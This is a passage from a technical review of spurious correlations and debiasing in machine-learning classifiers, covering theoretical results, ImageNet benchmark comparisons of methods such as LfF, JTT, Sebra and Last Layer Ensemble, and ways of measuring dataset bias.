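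1. The weights that define the target and those that define the spurious feature are correlated with the same sign in the seen and the unseen directions. The unseen directions count in proportion to how much the test data vary in them.
2. The full model's weight on the spurious feature is less than twice the weight that would minimise the test error.

In the example, the full model's weight on s is 1 and the weight that minimises error is 2/α, which again gives the range from 0 to 4.

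Removing the spurious feature can help one group and hurt another, because the result depends on how the test data vary. Khani and Liang show this by adding a third core feature to their example. Each core feature has a true weight of 2, and the spurious feature is the sum of the three, weighted by 1, 2 and −2. After training on a single example that contains only the first feature, the full model has implicit weights of 2, 2 and −2 on the core features, while the core model has weights of 2, 0 and 0. The full model is therefore exactly right for a group that varies only in the second feature, but its error is twice the core model's for a group that varies only in the third.

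### Balanced data are no guarantee

Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the feature is unrelated to the target, as in a balanced dataset. Khani and Liang's Corollary 2 shows this for cases with at least four core features and fewer training examples than features. For any list of spurious values and targets, unless the target is a fixed multiple of the spurious feature, one can construct training data and two test sets that all share those values and targets, such that the full model does better on one test set and the core model does better on the other.

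In one of Khani and Liang's examples, the target weights are [1, 0, 1, 0] and the spurious weights are [1, 1, −1, −1]. The training examples are [1, 0, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0, 0], with targets of 1 and 0. The spurious feature equals 1 in both, so it cannot distinguish them. The core model learns [1, 0, 0, 0], and the full model's implicit weights are [1, 0, −1/3, −1/3]. In the table, the first two test examples are Khani and Liang's, and the last two are invented to show the reverse.

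| Test example | Spurious feature | Target | Core model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2, 1, 0] | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| [0, 2, 0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| [0, −2, 1, −4] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [1, 3, −1, 4] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The core model is closer on the first two, while the full model is exactly right on the last two. The relation between the spurious feature and the target does not distinguish the two pairs.

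If p is at chance, a drop in accuracy cannot come from losing a predictive shortcut, but it need not come from emphasising mislabelled examples either. It can also occur because removing an irrelevant feature changes how the model fills gaps in its training data. The corollary proves only that such cases exist, not how common they are or how large the effect is in real datasets.

### Lipstick, earrings and toxic comments

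Khani and Liang also tested removing spurious features on three classification tasks, training on few labelled examples and averaging over 50 runs. In Double-MNIST, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side. The model must name the left digit, and the right one matches it 90% of the time. In their version of CelebA, the model predicts whether a celebrity is wearing lipstick, and earrings are the spurious feature. In the third task, the model identifies toxic Wikipedia comments, and the spurious features are 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black".

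| Task | Labelled examples | Full model | Core model | Full model, worst-case spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST | 1,000 | 92.7% | 92.1% | 47.3% |
| Lipstick | 1,000 | 83.5% | 82.5% | 66.7% |
| Toxic comments | 500 | 90.1% | 89.0% | 74.9% |

Removal lowers accuracy by about one point or less on each task. An answer counts as correct in the last column only if it stays correct whatever value the spurious feature takes, so that column shows how heavily the full model relies on the feature.

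The results for lipstick differ greatly between groups:

| Group | Share of images | Full model | Core model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |

Lower accuracy on the two bias-aligned groups reduces overall accuracy by 3.5 points, and higher accuracy on the two bias-conflicting groups raises it by 2.5, as expected if the model lost a shortcut. In Kuang and colleagues' low-prevalence experiments, however, accuracy also fell on bias-conflicting examples, which suggests damage. Comparing accuracy changes across groups is therefore a practical way to tell the two explanations apart, but it requires group labels.

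On the comments, removal cut the largest difference in accuracy between identity terms from 70.1 to 28.4 points for toxic comments, and from 20.5 to 1.8 points for non-toxic ones. It also greatly reduced accuracy for some groups. Accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" fell by 40 points, while accuracy on non-toxic comments containing the word rose by 19.

These experiments support the practical claim that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy, but they are weaker evidence for the theory. The correlation also holds in the test data, so losing a useful shortcut could explain the drops. On the two image tasks, the researchers removed only an extra input that stated the spurious feature. The right-hand digit and the earrings were still visible in the image, so the core model could still have used them to some extent.

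### Recovering the accuracy with unlabelled data

Khani and Liang's answer to the lost accuracy is robust self-training, which needs a known spurious feature and a supply of unlabelled examples:

1. Train the full model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled examples.
3. Train a core model on both sets, without access to the spurious feature.

In their linear setting, with more unlabelled examples than core features, they prove that the resulting model makes the same predictions as the full model. In the two-feature example, it learns the weights [2, α] on z₁ and z₂ directly, without using s, so changing s alone doesn't change its predictions. But the method also copies the full model's mistakes. If α is 5, the self-trained model has a weight of 5 on z₂, which is further from the true value of 2 than the core model's 0.

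In the experiments, self-training brought the core model back to 92.7% on Double-MNIST, the same as the full model, and to 83.2% on lipstick. It also kept most of the gain for the disadvantaged groups, which the theory does not predict. Accuracy on people wearing only earrings was 58.7%, compared with 33.3% for the full model. On toxic comments, self-training recovered only about half the loss, reaching 89.6%. Khani and Liang explain that part of this loss is unavoidable because some comments are toxic only in combination with a particular identity term and some labels are biased. The comparison lacks a core model trained on its own predictions for the unlabelled data, so one cannot tell how much of the recovery comes from the full model's labels and how much from the 50,000 extra images.

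The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool a model. Training on them makes a network more robust to them but often less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that this can happen in linear regression even if every added example has the correct label. Suppose the true weights on two features are 4 and 0, and the original training data do not cover either feature, so the model gives both a weight of 0. Adding one correctly labelled example in which both features equal 1 requires the weights to sum to 4, and the smallest solution is 2 and 2. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. If the first feature has a variance of 1 in the test data and the second has a variance of 10, the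 expected squared error rises from 16 to 44.

Targeted augmentation for debiasing also adds altered examples with unchanged labels, and this result shows that such examples can reduce accuracy even if the alterations are flawless. As with Khani and Liang's theorem, the problem comes from gaps in the training data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that it cannot occur once the original and added examples together cover every direction. They also prove that self-training avoids the loss in noiseless linear regression, and they found that on CIFAR-10 it improved both ordinary and robust accuracy over adversarial training alone. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) offers the intuition that a standard model trained on a few labels can already be accurate enough on ordinary inputs to label more of them.

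### How far the linear results reach

These proofs all assume noiseless data and more features than training examples. The effect should shrink as the data cover more directions. On Double-MNIST, the difference between the full and core models shrank as Khani and Liang added training examples, and Raghunathan and colleagues saw a similar trend for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has over a million labelled images, so an experiment with 1,000 labels may overstate how much accuracy removal would lose on ImageNet. But ImageNet also has a thousand classes and far more variation to cover.

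Real labels contain noise, which also changes the theory. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse linear regression with noisy labels and a spurious feature that adds nothing once the core feature is known. They measure reliance by pairing the spurious feature with an unrelated core feature, such as a boat's background with a truck, and checking whether the output still varies with the boat's label. With enough data and no penalty on large weights, average reliance is zero. A penalty often improves test accuracy when labels are noisy, but it also makes the model rely on the spurious feature. They prove that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution error lies in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty.

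Tuning a model purely for in-distribution accuracy can therefore leave it relying on a spurious feature that a perfect model would not need. Reducing the penalty to lower this reliance would slightly increase the error. The proof does not compare the tuned model with one that never had the spurious feature, so it does not show how much removing the feature would reduce accuracy.

Model size can create a similar conflict between average and worst-group accuracy. In a synthetic experiment, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that models with more parameters than needed to fit the data had lower average error than smaller ones, but their worst-group error was about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. Size was harmful in this experiment only when the data contained a spurious feature. When noise replaced that feature, a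 large model had the lowest worst-group error.

### Shortcuts and adversarial robustness

Giving up a shortcut can also make a classifier easier to attack. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, gave CIFAR-10 images a slight tint, mostly red for five of the classes and mostly green for the other five. They trained networks on versions in which tint and class were correlated to different degrees, and tested each network on images with the same correlation as its training data. A stronger correlation led to higher accuracy on both ordinary and adversarially altered test images. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlation was up to four times as large on the altered images.

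Moayeri and colleagues call the example contrived, and the benefit depends on the tint still matching the class at test time. Their explanation for a related result suggests why the benefit might occur. If a model uses both core and spurious features, an attacker with a limit on the total size of the change has to spread that change over more features. Adversarial training can therefore lead a network to use spurious features. Of ten ImageNet networks trained against attacks with such a limit, nine had a larger background gap on ImageNet-9 than ordinarily trained networks. When the limit applied instead to the largest change in any single pixel value, only five of ten did.

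## What debiasing has cost on ImageNet

Measured drops in ImageNet top-1 accuracy from debiasing range from almost nothing to more than ten points. The table combines results from Li and colleagues with one from Kappiyath and colleagues, who designed Sebra. The watermark gap is the drop in accuracy when a watermark is added to every validation image, and the carton gap is the rise in accuracy on carton images with the same watermark. The background gap is the difference in accuracy on ImageNet-9 between images with backgrounds from the same class and images with random backgrounds. Smaller gaps suggest that a model relies less on the watermark or background.

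| Layers trained | Method | Top-1 accuracy | Watermark gap | Carton gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | ERM | 76.39 | 25.40 | 30 | 5.19 |
| Last layer | LfF | 76.35 | 26.19 | 36 | 5.61 |
| Last layer | JTT | 76.33 | 26.40 | 32 | 5.55 |
| Last layer | DebiAN | 76.33 | 26.40 | 36 | 5.53 |
| Last layer | EIIL | 71.55 | 33.48 | 24 | 6.42 |
| Last layer | Last Layer Ensemble | 76.25 | 6.18 | 10 | 3.82 |
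| Whole network | ERM | 76.13 | 26.64 | 40 | 5.53 |
| Whole network | LfF | 70.26 | 17.57 | 40 | 8.10 |
| Whole network | JTT | 75.64 | 15.74 | 32 | 6.75 |
| Whole network | DebiAN | 74.05 | 20.00 | 30 | 7.29 |
| Whole network | EIIL | 65.42 | 19.71 | 42 | 8.66 |
| Whole network | Sebra | 74.89 | 14.77 | 25 | 3.15 |

The researchers chose ImageNet because it was already known to contain shortcuts, so these drops do not directly measure how much accuracy debiasing loses on shortcut-free data. Still, a method that lowers accuracy without reducing reliance on the known shortcuts has probably done harm.

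### Why the same methods look free in one paper and costly in another

LfF loses 0.04 points in Li and colleagues' main results and 5.87 points in the Sebra paper. The difference comes from which layers Li and colleagues trained. Their main results come from training only part of the network, but they also report results from training all of it, and the Sebra paper's figures for ERM, LfF, JTT and DebiAN match those exactly. The Sebra paper adds only the result for Sebra itself, so its figure for LfF is not an independent finding.

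Li and colleagues' last-layer procedure kept the accuracy of most methods close to ERM's. The features ERM had learned stayed fixed, so a method could only change how the classifier used them. Training also started from ERM's last layer, because this converged faster than starting from scratch. They tried three learning rates for each method and kept the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy. If a method tends to reduce accuracy, this selection favours learning rates that change the classifier little.

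LfF may also have stayed close to ERM because of how it was initialized. If its helper and main model both started from ERM's last layer, on the same fixed features, their losses would have been equal at first, and LfF with equal losses amounts to ordinary training.

The differences between LfF, JTT, DebiAN and ERM in the last-layer results are too small to interpret. LfF's 0.04-point drop in accuracy amounts to 20 of the 50,000 validation images, and Li and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs on ImageNet. Refitting ERM's last layer raised accuracy by 0.26 points and cut the carton gap from 40 to 30, both larger changes than LfF, JTT or DebiAN made. These three methods caused almost no loss of accuracy here, but they also brought no clear benefit.

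Debiasing can still reduce accuracy considerably when the features are fixed. EIIL lost 4.84 points of accuracy under the same procedure, and its watermark and background gaps both grew.

The Sebra paper also repeats the last-layer result for Last Layer Ensemble, 76.25%, beside the whole-network ERM baseline of 76.13%. The ensemble therefore appears to gain 0.12 points, but it lost 0.14 points against its own baseline of 76.39%.

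### What the lost accuracy bought

A gap can shrink because accuracy on ordinary images fell, even if accuracy on altered images hasn't improved. Subtracting the watermark gap from top-1 accuracy gives accuracy on watermarked images. The next table shows changes from ERM, in percentage points, when the whole network is trained.

| Method | Ordinary images | Watermarked images | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
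| LfF | −5.9 | +3.2 | +2.6 |
| JTT | −0.5 | +10.4 | +1.2 |
| DebiAN | −2.1 | +4.6 | +1.8 |
| EIIL | −10.7 | −3.8 | +3.1 |
| Sebra | −1.2 | +10.6 | −2.4 |

EIIL's watermark gap was almost seven points smaller than ERM's, but only because EIIL was less accurate on ordinary images. It also classified fewer watermarked images correctly than ERM did.

LfF improved on watermarked images, but its carton gap stayed at 40, so it probably still associated watermarks with cartons. It may have improved only because it became less sensitive to text covering the object. AugMix, a general-purpose augmentation that does not target any shortcut, reduced the watermark gap to 16.76 points while scoring 77.53% on ordinary images. So a network can become more resistant to the watermark without losing accuracy or using a debiasing method.

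The loss of known shortcuts cannot explain LfF's 5.9-point drop, because LfF's background gap grew and its accuracy on stylised images, where style transfer replaces the original textures, fell from 7.1% to 5.9%. LfF might have made the model give up a useful cue that nobody measured, but it more likely damaged the model. The drop is in the direction that Kuang and colleagues' results would predict, though it is smaller than the 24 points LfF lost on their unbiased digits and the 16 it lost on their unbiased photographs.

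JTT may have lost much less accuracy because its settings were mild. Li and colleagues repeated the misclassified images five times on ImageNet, compared with 100 times on UrbanCars, because 100 was impractical at this scale. They also trained the reference model for only one epoch, so it probably misclassified a large share of the images. If it got 80% wrong, repeating those images five times would raise their share of the training data from 80% to 95%, so training would differ little from ordinary training.

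### How Sebra works

Sebra is designed to rank the images in each class by how many spurious cues they contain. Kappiyath and colleagues assume that images with more such cues are easier to learn. In their example, most cows stand on grass in daylight and most camels stand in the desert at night. A network first separates the animals by terrain. If the images it has learned are removed, it starts to use the lighting. It learns the animals' own features only after the images it learned from lighting are removed too.

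The method has two phases. In the ranking phase, Sebra repeats these steps in each epoch:

1. It calculates p, the probability that the network gives to each remaining image's label.
2. It ranks the images for which p exceeds a threshold and removes them from training.
3. It trains on the rest, weighting each image by p^(1/β) so that the easier ones count more.

On ImageNet, the threshold was 0.1 and β was 1.42. An image with p = 0.05 therefore has a weight of 0.12, about three times the weight of an image with p = 0.01. Sebra emphasises easy images only to produce the ranking. LfF instead trains its main model with more emphasis on images that are hard for the helper.

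The second phase trains the classifier with ordinary cross-entropy and a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss pulls each image's features towards those of images in the same class that the network learned later, since these probably lack the image's spurious cues. It pushes them away from the features of other images in the class with the same rank, which probably share those cues. The cow on grass would move closer to a cow on a beach and further from other cows on grass.

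Among the whole-network methods in the first table, only Sebra reduced all three gaps. Losing 1.24 points of accuracy seems reasonable for those improvements, though the comparison is not very reliable. Kappiyath and colleagues describe four runs per experiment, but for ImageNet they give no standard deviations and do not name the network they used. They also took their ERM figure from someone else's experiment.

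Their results do not show that Sebra would be harmless on shortcut-free data. Without spurious cues, the ranking would mostly reflect how hard each image is to classify. Kappiyath and colleagues found that mislabelled and unusual images rank last, and they acknowledge that the method is sensitive to label noise. The contrastive loss could then pull typical images towards mislabelled ones. Pushing apart images of equal rank could also damage the model's representation of the core feature, as U-EnD can when its clusters reflect the class.

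### Why reducing one shortcut can strengthen another

Li and colleagues call this problem a Whac-A-Mole dilemma, after the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one. If two cues predict the label and a method suppresses only one of them, the model can still easily reduce the training loss by using the other.

Timing is a problem for methods that use a helper model, because networks learn different shortcuts at different times. After one epoch on UrbanCars, an ERM network's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and with the second object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. A helper stopped after one epoch therefore mainly reveals the background shortcut, while one stopped later reveals more of the object shortcut.

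EIIL's results depended on how long its helper was trained. With a helper trained for one epoch, the background gap fell from 15.3 to 4.2 points, but the object gap rose from 11.2 to 24.7. With two epochs, the object gap fell to 6.8 and the background gap rose to 21.5. In-distribution accuracy was 95.5% both times, so measuring it would not have revealed that the classifier had switched shortcuts.

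LfF with a second helper scored 76.38% on ImageNet using last-layer retraining, but its background gap was 5.70 points and its watermark gap was 26.95 points, both slightly larger than ERM's.

Altering images to remove one cue can leave another intact or make it clearer. Style transfer removes much of an object's texture but preserves the outlines of watermark characters, and sometimes makes faint ones more visible. Background replacement also keeps the watermark, because it lies over the carton. Li and colleagues found a carton gap of 52 points in a network trained only on stylised images, compared with 40 points for ordinary training.

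Augmentation meant only to improve accuracy can have the same effect. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes their labels according to area, so a large patch of background contributes more to the label than a small object does. CutMix raised whole-network ImageNet accuracy from 76.13% to 78.58%, but the background gap grew from 5.53 to 6.25 points. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.9% to 47.4%, which is stronger evidence that CutMix can increase reliance on backgrounds.

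The evidence from ImageNet is weaker than that from UrbanCars because many of the increases are small. With last-layer training, background and texture augmentation each raised the carton gap from 30 to 36 points, but the class has only 50 validation images, so six points is three images. The increase in LfF's background gap with whole-network training, from 5.53 to 8.10 points, is more substantial because it corresponds to about 100 of the 4,050 test images.

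### Targeted augmentation and Last Layer Ensemble

Targeted augmentation reduces accuracy only slightly when only the last layer is retrained. Li and colleagues tested three kinds and always kept the original images in the training data. Watermark augmentation adds random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters of varying size and position. Background augmentation cuts out the object and pastes it onto a background from another class. Texture augmentation uses style transfer.

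| Added training images | Top-1 accuracy | Watermark gap | Carton gap | Background gap | Accuracy on stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 76.39 | 25.40 | 30 | 5.19 | 7.0 |
| Watermarked | 76.32 | 5.78 | 14 | 5.34 | 7.0 |
| New backgrounds | 76.03 | 25.01 | 36 | 4.67 | 7.6 |
| Stylised | 75.94 | 25.93 | 36 | 5.66 | 12.0 |
| All three, single last layer | 76.03 | 6.71 | 18 | 5.08 | 9.2 |
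| All three, Last Layer Ensemble | 76.25 | 6.18 | 10 | 3.82 | 15.3 |

Each augmentation clearly helps with its own cue, though the improvement on backgrounds is small. Watermark augmentation has the best trade-off, removing over three-quarters of the watermark gap while lowering accuracy by 0.07 points. A method can therefore greatly reduce sensitivity to a known cue with almost no loss of accuracy, at least when the cue rarely helps on the validation set.

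Li and colleagues designed Last Layer Ensemble (LLE) to avoid conflicts between the augmentations. It has one shared set of features and four last layers, one for the original images and one for each kind of altered image. Another small classifier estimates which kind of image the input is and weights the four layers' outputs accordingly. The prediction for a stylised photograph, for example, should depend mostly on the layer trained with stylised images. Replacing this weighting with a simple average lowered accuracy to 75.82% and increased the watermark gap to 17.77 points.

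The weighting may also explain why LLE loses so little accuracy. Its prediction for an ordinary-looking photograph should depend mostly on the layer trained on original images, which could still use the shortcuts. LLE would then keep its accuracy on the standard validation set but become only slightly more robust on natural photographs with unusual backgrounds.

Results on other test sets are consistent with this explanation. LLE more than doubled accuracy on stylised images but raised it only from 36.10% to 36.67% on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects with unusual backgrounds, viewpoints and rotations. Because ObjectNet changes more than the background, the small gain does not prove that LLE still relies on backgrounds. On ImageNet-v2, accuracy fell slightly, from 63.48% to 63.34%.

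LLE also lowered accuracy only slightly in larger networks that had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images before learning the labels. Li and colleagues tested three of these networks, vision transformers called MAE models. LLE lowered accuracy from 83.72% to 83.68% in the smallest, from 85.95% to 85.84% in the next and from 86.89% to 86.84% in the largest. The background gap shrank by 0.8 to 0.9 points in each. In a model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, accuracy rose from 85.29% to 85.37%. The carton gap shrank less consistently, from 24 to 6 in the smallest MAE model but only from 30 to 28 in the largest.

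### Training on stylised images

Stylised images can reduce accuracy much more when they replace the original training images. Geirhos and colleagues, who created the texture-shape conflict test, trained whole networks in three ways: on stylised images alone, on stylised and original images together, and on both followed by further training on the originals. The table compares these networks with ones in which only the last layer was retrained on the same kinds of images. The last two columns give accuracy on artistic depictions (ImageNet-R) and damaged photographs (ImageNet-C).

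| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 76.0 | 23.8 | 39.8 |
| Whole network, stylised | 60.3 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| Whole network, both | 74.6 | 27.6 | 45.7 |
| Whole network, both, then original | 76.8 | 25.6 | 42.3 |
| Last layer, stylised | 65.1 | 24.6 | 36.7 |
| Last layer, both | 74.5 | 27.2 | 40.7 |

Training on stylised images alone lowers ImageNet accuracy by almost 16 points. Much of this drop could come from the lack of ordinary photographs in training, so it is not a fair estimate of the effect of giving up texture. Adding the original images reduces the drop to 1.4 points and gives better results on both robustness tests.

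Further training on original images produces a network that beats an ordinarily trained one on all three test sets. This is evidence that robustness need not reduce ImageNet accuracy, though longer or more varied training could explain part of the gain. On the conflict test, the network follows shape rather than texture on 20.5% of the images, compared with 21.4% for the ordinarily trained network, so its better robustness does not seem to come from preferring shape.

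Last-layer retraining on both kinds of images lowers accuracy by 1.5 points in this table, but by only 0.45 in Li and colleagues' experiment. Some of the difference may arise because the procedure in this table fits a new last layer from scratch, whereas theirs starts from ERM's weights. Starting close to ERM could again make the loss of accuracy from debiasing look smaller.

Last-layer retraining can also reduce reliance on backgrounds. On the nine classes of ImageNet-9, retraining the last layer on original images and copies with random backgrounds improved accuracy on images with random backgrounds and slightly lowered it on the originals. A small loss on the originals is expected because their backgrounds help predict the class.

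### Removing a cue without retraining

Neuhaus and colleagues propose a more selective method, SpuFix, which changes only the scores of classes for which they have identified a harmful feature. Their earlier analysis breaks each class score into contributions from different directions in the network's features. SpuFix subtracts the contribution of each direction marked as spurious, but only if it is positive:

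new class score = old class score − sum of max(spurious contribution, 0)

Suppose "hummingbird" has a score of 12, and the bird-feeder direction contributes 3 of those points. SpuFix lowers the score to 9. If the feeder direction contributed −1 instead, SpuFix would leave the score at 12. The network needs no further training, and classes without a marked feature keep their original scores.

To use SpuFix on another network, Neuhaus and colleagues choose the direction in its features whose activation varies most closely with that of the original feeder direction across the hummingbird training images. They therefore don't have to label the features again for each network.

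The table shows some of their results. The spurious score is the model's rating on Spurious ImageNet, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spurious score before | Spurious score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet only | 84.8 | 84.8 | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5, ImageNet only | 87.1 | 87.1 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
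| BEiT-L, larger pretraining set | 88.6 | 88.6 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| EVA-G, larger pretraining set | 89.8 | 89.8 | 0.919 | 0.925 |

Neuhaus and colleagues found the features in the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which is also the network that changes most. They consider its 0.6-point loss in accuracy a good sign, because several of the new errors occur on images where the labelled object is not visible. In some cropped pictures labelled "puck", for example, the network could give the right answer only by using the surroundings, so a model that stops using this shortcut should lose that accuracy.

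SpuFix changes the stronger models' accuracy by at most 0.1 points, but its benefit is also small. It closes about 36% of the gap to a perfect spurious score for the adversarially trained network and 8% for ConvNeXt-L. The stronger models may represent the cues differently, so that the matching direction captures only part of each cue. SpuFix also cannot address cues that the original search missed.

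### Describing possible cues with language models

LLE and SpuFix require someone to identify the cues first. *MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues) automates this step. One model describes each training image in short tags, and a language model then selects the tags that are irrelevant to the class. For a photograph of a dog on a couch, the irrelevant tags might include "couch", "pillow" and "red".

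A third model turns the irrelevant tags into a vector, and a small extra layer computes class scores from it. During training, MAVias adds these to the main classifier's scores. If the couch already makes "dog" the likely answer, the combined loss is low and the main classifier learns less from that image. Another loss term keeps the two sets of scores in proportion. At test time, MAVias uses only the main classifier.

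Sarridis and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-9, with five runs per method. They compared it with several other methods, including spectral decoupling (SD), which penalises large class scores to stop easy cues from dominating training. The table shows accuracy on four versions of the test images. Lower is better in the last column, because those images show only a background.

| Method | Original | Random background | Object on black | Background only |
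|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.69 | 85.06 | 93.12 | 44.74 |
| LfF | 94.34 | 81.47 | 88.99 | 44.46 |
| JTT | 97.71 | 86.16 | 92.09 | 36.62 |
| DebiAN | 97.89 | 85.64 | 93.06 | 45.00 |
| SD | 98.16 | 88.92 | 93.71 | 40.81 |
| MAVias | 96.92 | 89.64 | 91.90 | 32.48 |

MAVias loses 0.77 points on the original images and gains 4.58 on random backgrounds, as one would expect if it stops using the background as a shortcut. But it also loses 1.22 points when the object appears on a black background, which losing that shortcut cannot explain. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that ERM benefits from cues in the object itself, such as its colour. Another possibility is that MAVias discourages the use of some core features. The tags it treats as irrelevant include "fur" for carnivores, many of which have fur.

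LfF loses accuracy on the original images, on images with random backgrounds and on objects against black, and it hardly improves on backgrounds alone, which again looks like damage. JTT and DebiAN lose no accuracy on the original images, which suggests that methods using a helper model are not always harmful.

SD does better than ERM on all four versions, which have nine broad classes, so robustness and ordinary accuracy can improve together. But when Li and colleagues used SD to train the whole network on the full set of 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 76.13% to 70.19% and the background gap grew from 5.53 to 10.89 points. They had already reduced the penalty from 0.1, the value Sarridis and colleagues used, to 0.0001 because the larger one worked poorly on ImageNet.

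## Whether one can tell if a dataset contains a shortcut

An accuracy drop on ImageNet is hard to interpret partly because nobody has a complete list of ImageNet's shortcuts. A reliable test for shortcuts would settle much of the dispute. Practitioners could skip debiasing when the test found nothing, and researchers could measure the cost of debiasing on data that had passed the test. Several tests exist, but they answer different questions:

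- Is a feature correlated with the label in the data?
- Would a model trained on the data use the feature?
- Would using it cause errors where people deploy the model?

*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, first searches the data for spurious correlations and then uses causal analysis to check which ones the trained model relies on, since it may rely on only some of them. It defines an attribute value a as spuriously correlated with a label y if the label's probability given that value, P(y | a), differs from its overall probability, P(y).

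Taken literally, this definition covers almost every feature, because the two probabilities are rarely exactly equal in a finite dataset. A practical test therefore needs a threshold. The definition also covers core features, since a photograph with black and white stripes is far more likely than average to show a zebra. So a correlation alone cannot show that a feature is harmful.

### Measuring a suspected attribute

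The simplest case is one in which someone already suspects an attribute, such as background, and has labelled every image with it. Kuang and colleagues measure the magnitude of the bias separately for each value a of the attribute s:

magnitude of a = KL(P(y), P(y | s = a)) = sum over classes of P(y) × ln(P(y) / P(y | s = a))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if images with this value have the same mix of classes as the whole dataset.

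In this invented set of 1,000 bird photographs, half show waterbirds:

| Background | Photographs | Waterbirds | Landbirds | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.51 |
| Forest | 300 | 120 | 180 | 0.02 |
| Sky | 600 | 290 | 310 | 0.001 |

For water, the magnitude is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. At a threshold of 0.1, only water counts as biased, so the prevalence (the share of images with a biased value) is 0.10. At a threshold of 0.01, forest counts too, and the prevalence is 0.40. In a benchmark with two equally common classes and a background that matches the bird 95% of the time, both backgrounds would have a magnitude of 0.83 and the prevalence would be 1.

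At a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of only 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, against 1 in the usual benchmarks. They also give a theoretical reason to expect low prevalence in natural data. For an attribute with two values and a task with two classes, both values can be strongly biased only if the attribute is about as common as the class it goes with. If a watermark appears on 5% of images, and 90% of those images belong to one of two equally common classes, the magnitude is 0.51 for images with the watermark but only about 0.001 for images without it. There are exceptions, such as the CelebA photographs, where heavy makeup and gender are correlated in the same way as the features in the artificial benchmarks.

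The measure corrects some faults in earlier ones. Some researchers used P(y | s = a) alone, which can be high without any correlation. If 95% of the photographs show waterbirds, about 95% of those with water in the background will show waterbirds too, even if background and bird are unrelated. Nam and colleagues used entropy, which is the same for a class mix of 80:20 as for one of 20:80, although the divergence between the two is 0.83.

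However, the divergence is unreliable for rare values, because it is infinite whenever a value never occurs with one of the classes. If three photographs share an unusual background, all three will show the same kind of bird a quarter of the time by chance, which makes the divergence infinite. In ImageNet, any cue that appears in fewer than 1,000 images must be missing from at least one of the 1,000 classes, so its divergence would be infinite unless one adjusted the counts.

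The result also depends on how one divides a continuous attribute. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), for example, reduced cues such as background colour and object size to two values. If medium-sized objects mostly belonged to one class, and small and large ones to another, dividing the images into "small" and "large" could hide the correlation.

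A model may use the attribute even when the bias has a low magnitude. Kuang and colleagues were surprised that models pick up real-world biases with such low magnitudes.

### Usefulness and detectability in medical data

A model can exploit an attribute only if it can recognise that attribute in the input. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each attribute on utility and detectability. Utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label, after a correction for chance. Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the image, text or patient record.

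If most malignant skin lesions came from older patients, a model could appear to detect a patient's age just by recognising the cancer. To prevent this, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate age predictor for each diagnosis. They do not split the data by label when the label is a consequence of the input, as in predicting deaths from patient records, because splitting it could create a correlation that was not there before.

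They audited 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, which models must classify as malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The most likely shortcuts were the year and the image size, which may indicate the camera or the clinic. The models could still detect the original image size even though all images were resized and cropped to the same dimensions before the audit. Skin colour was fairly detectable but had no utility, meaning that using it would not help a model.

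The audit also shows that a network can represent an attribute without using it in its predictions, so finding the attribute in the network's features is not enough to identify a shortcut. Sex had almost no utility, but Drenkow and colleagues could still predict it from the features of a network trained to recognise malignant lesions, with an F1 score of 0.77 out of 1.

The scores are not comparable between datasets, so no general cutoff separates safe attributes from dangerous ones. Drenkow and colleagues address this with a calibration:

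1. They add an easily visible artificial mark to the images and control how strongly it is correlated with the diagnosis.
2. They train a model on these images.
3. They test it on images where the mark always indicates the wrong diagnosis.

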